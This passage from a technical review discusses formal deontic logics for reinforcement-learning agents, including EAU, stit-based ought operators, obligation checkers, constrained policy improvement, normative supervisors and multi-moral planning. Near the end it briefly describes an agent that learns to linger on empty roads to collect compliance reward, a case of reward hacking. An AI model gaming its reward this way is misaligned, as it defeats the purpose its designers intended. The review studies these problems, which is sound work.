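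EAU is subject to Ross's paradox, a puzzle in deontic logic that Shea-Blymyer and Abbas don't mention. If you ought to mail a letter, it seems odd to infer that you ought to mail it or burn it. The inference is valid in EAU because if every optimal action guarantees $A$, it also guarantees "$A$ or $B$", which is true wherever $A$ is. A nurse robot that ought to help a patient therefore also ought to help the patient or drop them. Likewise, a robot that ought to ensure a 90 percent chance of success also ought to ensure a 30 percent chance. These results are harmless if "ought to ensure $A$" means "nobody can act optimally here without ensuring $A$", but they are misleading if it is read as an instruction, since the robot can't satisfy the original obligation by dropping the patient.

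### Duties or a description of the reward?

Some researchers in machine ethics give an agent a reward function and let it learn, an approach close to consequentialism, on which the rightness of an act depends on its results. Others write down norms and have the agent deduce what to do, which is closer to duty-based ethics, on which some acts are required or forbidden even when breaking the rule would turn out better. EAU appears to combine the two approaches, since it derives statements about what the agent ought to do from a utility function. A hospital could compare these statements with its own rules, which it couldn't do with a table of rewards. The obligations also come from the same numbers that drive the agent's choices, so they can't diverge from those numbers as a separate set of rules could.

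However, the derivation doesn't test whether the utility function is any good. In the truck example, if a designer mistakenly assigned values of 20 and 22 to the two histories in which the car keeps its speed and hits the truck, then the car ought to hit the truck. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas explain having an obligation as trying to meet it, and they write that an agent that modifies its reward function gives itself new obligations. A person, by contrast, can't usually get rid of a duty by starting to want something else. Shea-Blymyer's survey notes that norms commonly come from outside the agent, and it stretches the term to cover norms that arise from the agent itself.

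The result is loose even as a description of what the agent pursues. The car that ought to change lanes also ought to cross the lane marking, which is a side effect rather than an aim. The checker also uses the rewards in the MDP, not the policy the machine learned, so a badly trained machine may be pursuing something else.

The derived obligations also aren't as firm as defenders of duty-based ethics want. Suppose that waiting at a crossing is worth 0 and driving on is worth 2, except for a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting somebody, which is worth −1,000. Driving on has an expected utility of about 1, so the car ought to drive on. Under Horty's logic, the car would have no obligation either way. If the penalty for hitting somebody were large enough, the car ought to wait instead, but for any finite penalty, there is a risk small enough that the car ought to drive on.

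Shea-Blymyer and Abbas state that neither EAU nor Horty's logic commits to a particular ethical framework, and that "utilitarian" refers only to using utilities to evaluate histories. That fairly answers the charge that they build in utilitarian morality, but it also means that any moral authority must come from the values someone puts in. In Horty's work, those values are meant to be moral. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, who build on him, use the term "deontic utility" and explicitly don't identify it with what an agent prefers. It belongs to the whole group of agents, and might be their total or average welfare, or a measure that also accounts for distribution. EAU uses a reward function for these values. Its results are plausible duties if the reward measures what matters morally, but a reward that measures delivery times yields only facts about how to deliver quickly.

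Ramírez Abarca and Broersen also use expected utility, but they take the probabilities from the agent's beliefs. In their example, a patient needs surgery, and the anesthetic is deadly for anyone who has recently eaten. The patient has eaten, but the chart is wrong and the doctor doesn't know. Giving the anesthetic is worth 1 if the patient's stomach is empty and −1 if it isn't, and withholding it is worth 0. Given the facts, the doctor ought to withhold it. If she is, say, 90 percent confident that the patient hasn't eaten, giving it has an expected value of 0.8, so given her beliefs she ought to give it. Their logic has a separate operator for each "ought", which helps explain why one might excuse her for giving it. EAU has one "ought", based on the probabilities in the designer's model, so it can't represent this difference.

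Van Berkel and Lyon don't use utilities. Their models mark at least one of an agent's choices at each moment as ideal, and the agent ought to ensure whatever is true throughout the ideal choices. They prove that their axioms capture exactly what is valid in these models, and they show how to convert the models into utilitarian ones without changing which formulas are valid. So a stit logic of "ought" doesn't need a utility function. A believer in strict duties could mark the ideal choices directly and reason by the same rules. This weakens the claim that EAU unites two kinds of ethics, because the duty-like part comes from the logic, which is compatible with almost any view about what makes a choice ideal.

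Makarova and Abbas later face the same issue when they start with an obligation and look for a reward that would produce it. They imagine a home-care robot whose mission reward favors finishing its tasks quickly, while custom demands that breakfast follow the shower and medication follow breakfast, except on fasting days. The custom is an obligation in EAU only if the robot maximizes a second, "deontic" reward by respecting it. They never construct this reward, and they suspect that no step-by-step reward would work for some obligations. One would then have to assign utilities to whole histories, but deciding which histories deserve the highest utilities would require writing down the obligation first. They call this a circularity and admit that it goes against the basic premise that obligations come from utilities.

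In practice, the later papers start from the obligation. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2024) gives a delivery drone an obligation to avoid a playground, although the policy that maximizes its reward may violate that obligation. Under the 2022 definition, a statement is an obligation of the drone only if the drone's optimal actions guarantee it.

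## Can a designer find a system's unexpected obligations and change its behavior?

A designer can use the 2022 checker to test any obligation they think of, but the worrying obligations may be ones nobody thought of. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas imagine a designer who checks that a nurse robot ought to help its patient but would be surprised to learn that it sometimes ought to speed away afterward. The designer could read a list of every obligation up to a certain length, but even for short formulas the list can exceed 100,000 entries, most of them useless. For example, one obligation drawn at random on a small test grid concerned the chance of staying in state 13 until reaching state 0. It holds trivially because state 13 is a wall that the agent can never enter.

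### Searching for interesting obligations

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore built a tool that learns which obligations a designer finds interesting. Each formula has an unknown score from 0 to 100, and the only way to learn a score is to ask the designer. *Bayesian optimization* suits problems like this, where every measurement is expensive. It fits a cheap statistical model to the scores collected so far and uses the model to choose what to measure next. The tool works as follows:

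1. The designer scores ten random formulas that the checker has confirmed as obligations of the agent.
2. A Gaussian process, a model that gives both a prediction and its uncertainty, treats formulas as strings of symbols and predicts similar scores for similar strings.
3. A genetic algorithm recombines and mutates formulas to find those with the largest expected improvement.
4. The designer scores the most promising formula that passes the checker, and the tool returns to step 2.

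After a fixed number of rounds, the genetic algorithm runs once more and produces a batch of valid formulas with high predicted scores.

Four computer science graduate students who knew logic and MDPs tried the tool on "cliff-world", a grid where an agent has to get past walls to a goal without falling off a cliff. Each move goes in the intended direction 70 percent of the time and in each of the other three directions 10 percent of the time. The students had to imagine that they had trained the agent as a black box, and to judge whether it had the obligations they expected, which were to reach the goal reliably and avoid the cliff.

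After the ten initial formulas and 20 rounds of search, each student scored a mix of ten optimized formulas and ten random valid ones. The optimized formulas averaged 66 and the random ones 13. Optimized formulas filled 95 percent (19 out of 20) of the places in the students' top quartiles.

This is a large difference, but the baseline is weak because most random formulas are trivial. Filtering out every formula about unreachable states might have closed part of the gap, and the study did not compare against formulas the students wrote themselves. Cliff-world also has no ethical content, as Shea-Blymyer and Abbas acknowledge.

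The model was good at separating interesting formulas from dull ones but not at ranking the interesting ones. Its predictions correlated with the students' scores at 0.77 overall, but at only 0.16 among the optimized formulas. For those formulas, its typical error was about 24 points, which is larger than the error of about 21 points from predicting their average score every time.

It's also unclear whether the tool finds *unexpected* obligations. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas observed that the search sometimes concentrated on one proposition that a student liked and left out others that might have been as interesting. So a designer who gives high scores to formulas about the goal will get more of them. A better test would be to plant a mistake in the reward function and count how many people find it with and without the tool.

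### What two of the obligations mean

One student was interested in whether the agent would reach its goal, and the tool produced

$$\otimes[\alpha\ cstit: \neg P_{\leq 0.6}[\text{eventually } goal]]$$

The formula only denies an upper bound, so it means that the agent could still have a good chance of getting there after its best first move, not that it probably will. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas note that this is true whatever the first move is. The agent would therefore have this obligation under any reward function, even one that rewarded it for jumping off the cliff, so the formula describes the grid rather than the agent's values.

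The second example, from a student interested in the agent's specific decisions, is more informative:

$$\otimes[\alpha\ cstit: P_{\geq 0.6}[\text{eventually in state } 15]]$$

State 15 is next to the start, on the side away from the cliff. A lower bound must hold for every policy the agent might follow later, so only a first move toward state 15 can guarantee 60 percent. The obligation therefore shows that the agent's best first move is toward the safer route. But the designer could have learned this from the optimal policy, which the checker computes anyway.

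### From the next action to the whole policy

Both examples are hard to interpret because the 2022 checker fixes only the first action. In their 2024 paper, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas turn to *strategic obligations*, which concern what an optimal policy ensures when the agent follows it at every step. Fixing a policy removes the agent's choices from the MDP and leaves a *Markov chain*, in which only chance determines what happens next, so each event has a single probability. If an optimal nurse robot always helps its patient in the end, it has a strategic obligation to do so, even though it could have sat idle. A strategic obligation to reach the goal in cliff-world with at least 60 percent probability would be the assurance that the first student wanted.

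Shea-Blymyer and Abbas illustrate their algorithms on small gridworlds and on DAC-MDPs, models that approximate the decisions of a neural network. A result about a DAC-MDP applies to the network only as far as the approximation is accurate.

The 2024 paper also covers *contrary-to-duty* obligations, which apply once an agent has violated another duty. AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025) gives an example from driving. A car should keep 10 meters from the vehicles in front and behind, and if the vehicle behind gets closer, the car should slow down to leave more space in front. In an MDP, a designer can look for such duties by starting the check in a state where the violation has already happened, since an optimal policy specifies an action there too.

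For example, a designer can ask what a delivery drone ought to do once it is above a playground it should have avoided. If the reward function doesn't account for the playground, the best route from there might be straight across it. A designer who checked only the drone's duty to avoid the playground would miss this.

### Changing what the machine does

Suppose Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's drone ought to ensure at least a 75 percent chance of avoiding the playground, but the policy that earns the most reward doesn't. Their second algorithm takes that policy as its reference and modifies it until it meets the obligation.

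Meeting the obligation may reduce the drone's utility. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas argue that working with logical formulas makes such trade-offs more transparent than adjusting rewards does. A designer can compare the 75 percent figure with the lost utility and see that the obligation still allows a one in four chance of flying over the playground.

The update changes the drone's policy but not its reward function. If the optimal policy violated the obligation before the update, it still does. By the definition of a strategic obligation, the updated drone therefore has no obligation to avoid the playground, although it now behaves as if it had one. The 2022 work derived obligations from the reward function, whereas here the designer chooses the obligation and imposes it on a drone whose reward is maximized by other behavior.

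### Maximizing reward within a constraint

Makarova and Abbas make this reversal explicit. The reward represents the agent's mission, a PCTL formula $\phi$ represents the norm, and the task is to find

$$\max_{\pi\,:\,s_0 \models_\pi \phi} V_\pi(s_0)$$

Here $V_\pi(s_0)$ is the expected discounted reward from the starting state $s_0$ under policy $\pi$. The condition below "max" restricts the search to policies under which $\phi$ is true in $s_0$.

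Their algorithm adapts *policy improvement*, a standard method that improves a policy one state at a time. It begins with a policy that satisfies $\phi$, which might require the agent to reach some target with probability at least $\lambda$. At each state, it calculates the probability of reaching the target for each action, assuming the agent takes that action and then follows the current policy. It discards every action for which this probability is below $\lambda$, and switches to the best remaining action if that increases utility. It stops when a full pass over the states changes nothing.

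Makarova and Abbas state a theorem that this procedure always ends with a policy that satisfies the constraint and is a local optimum, meaning that no permitted change at a single state would increase utility. They argue that every policy along the way satisfies the constraint, and that each change increases utility, so no policy comes up twice. Since there are only finitely many policies, the procedure must end, and when it does, no such change remains.

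The first step of the proof fails for the algorithm as printed. Suppose a robot must have at least a 40 percent chance of reaching its charger. From the start, it reaches a junction half the time and a dead end otherwise. At the junction, a careful action reaches the charger with probability 0.9, and an action that earns more reward reaches it with probability 0.5. The careful policy satisfies the constraint because $0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.45$. The other action passes the test at the junction because 0.5 is above 0.4, so the algorithm switches to it. The chance of reaching the charger from the start is then 0.25, which violates the constraint. Recalculating the chance from the start before accepting each change would repair the algorithm, and the rest of the proof would then work.

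Even with this repair, the theorem guarantees only a local optimum. Makarova and Abbas tested the algorithm on two small MDPs, trying every policy to find the true optimum for comparison. On the first, with four states, the algorithm found the best policy. On the second, a six-state model of a robot on a grid, it stopped at a utility of 26.03 when the best possible was 78.71. The starting policy was only one change away from a best policy, but the algorithm considered a different state first, made a change there that raised utility from 14.64 to 26.03, and never made the other change.

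The usual remedy is to pick a random permitted action some of the time, even if it lowers utility. Makarova and Abbas ran this version 100 times at each of several levels of randomness. With too little randomness, the algorithm often stayed stuck, and with too much, it didn't settle on a policy. On a task where the robot needed at least an 85 percent chance of reaching a goal without first entering a hazard, the algorithm found the optimum in 42 of 100 runs at the best setting, a modest rate for a problem with six states. A policy that misses the optimum can still satisfy the norm, so the robot can be less effective without behaving less ethically.

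### Can a hidden reward explain the imposed duty?

Makarova and Abbas postulate an implicit "deontic" reward but never construct it. They can count an imposed norm as an obligation in EAU only because of this reward. The problem then has two levels, since the goal is to find the policy that is best for the mission among all those that maximize the implicit reward.

A small invented example confirms their suspicion that no step-by-step reward would work for some norms, in this case one with a probability threshold. A drone can choose between three routes, with chances of 0, 0.2 and 0.5 of ending up over the playground. The 75 percent norm permits the first two routes and forbids the third. Let $u$ be the value of ending up over the playground and $v$ the value of ending up elsewhere. A route with chance $p$ is then worth

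$$pu + (1-p)v$$

If $v$ is greater than $u$, only the first route is optimal. If $u$ is greater, only the third is, and if they are equal, all three are. So no choice of values makes exactly the first two routes optimal. If the designer settles for making $v$ greater, the drone always takes the safest route and loses the leeway the threshold was meant to allow.

Assigning values to whole histories instead is circular, as Makarova and Abbas concede, because one has to consult the norm to know which routes deserve a high value. The implicit reward therefore adds nothing to the written norm.

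### Other ways to impose norms

Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues at TU Wien start from written norms rather than deriving them from utilities. In *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, they add a separate module to a trained agent. Before each move, a theorem prover identifies which available actions would violate a norm, and the agent picks the best of the rest according to its learned policy. They tested this on a "vegan" version of the arcade game Pac-Man in which the player must not eat ghosts, a ban that lowers the maximum score from 2,170 to 1,370.

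A designer can change the norms without retraining the agent, and can trace why the module blocked a move. The module can also handle situations in which every action violates a norm. It scores each action by subtracting the number of norms violated from the number complied with, and chooses the "lesser evil". EAU has no counterpart because an agent in EAU never has an obligation it can't meet. But the module considers only the next move and doesn't use probabilities, so the agent can end up in a position with no good options. In a "vegetarian" version, where Pac-Man could eat one kind of ghost, Neufeld and colleagues achieved full compliance only after adding norms they had identified from recorded games.

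Neufeld (2023), in *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, combines this filter with training that penalizes violations, and judges the two techniques "effective, albeit flawed" and best used together. Penalties avoid a problem with rewarding compliance. As AIhub explains, a rule such as "if there are pedestrians at the crossing, stop" is true whenever there are no pedestrians, so an agent rewarded for satisfying it may learn to linger on empty roads. The group's 2025 method penalizes violations instead, ranks the norms, and calculates how large each penalty has to be. They prove that if the norms don't conflict, an agent that learns optimal behavior minimizes violations. Penalties can achieve this because minimizing violations is a different aim from keeping their probability below a threshold, which the implicit reward in the drone example failed to do.

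All these methods assume that someone has settled which norms or values apply. Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, drop this assumption. Their *Multi-Moral Markov Decision Process* contains several moral theories, which the people responsible for the system can rank or leave tied. Their method compares policies by looking back from each possible outcome. A policy is open to criticism from an outcome if another policy could have avoided a moral violation there and was foreseeably better by the same theory. The method chooses the policy with the lowest total of these criticisms, weighted by the probability of each outcome.

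In Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's example, Hal has lost his insulin and can either wait for a delivery or steal some from his neighbor Carla, which puts her at risk. In a simple version, waiting leads to Hal's death with probability 0.84, and a utilitarian would criticize the decision whenever he dies. Someone who holds that stealing is forbidden would criticize stealing whatever the outcome, so with probability 1.0. If the two theories rank equally, Hal should therefore wait, even though stealing has the higher expected utility. In a longer version, where Hal risks death every ten minutes, he should steal according to the method, unless Carla's welfare ranks above his, in which case he should wait.

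EAU can't represent this kind of disagreement, because a designer has to combine all the moral considerations into one number before the derivation begins. The added detail in Kolker and colleagues' method requires a lot of computation. The longer version of the insulin problem has only 286 combinations of state and time, and they expect the computation to grow exponentially, so they recommend their current algorithm only for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny.
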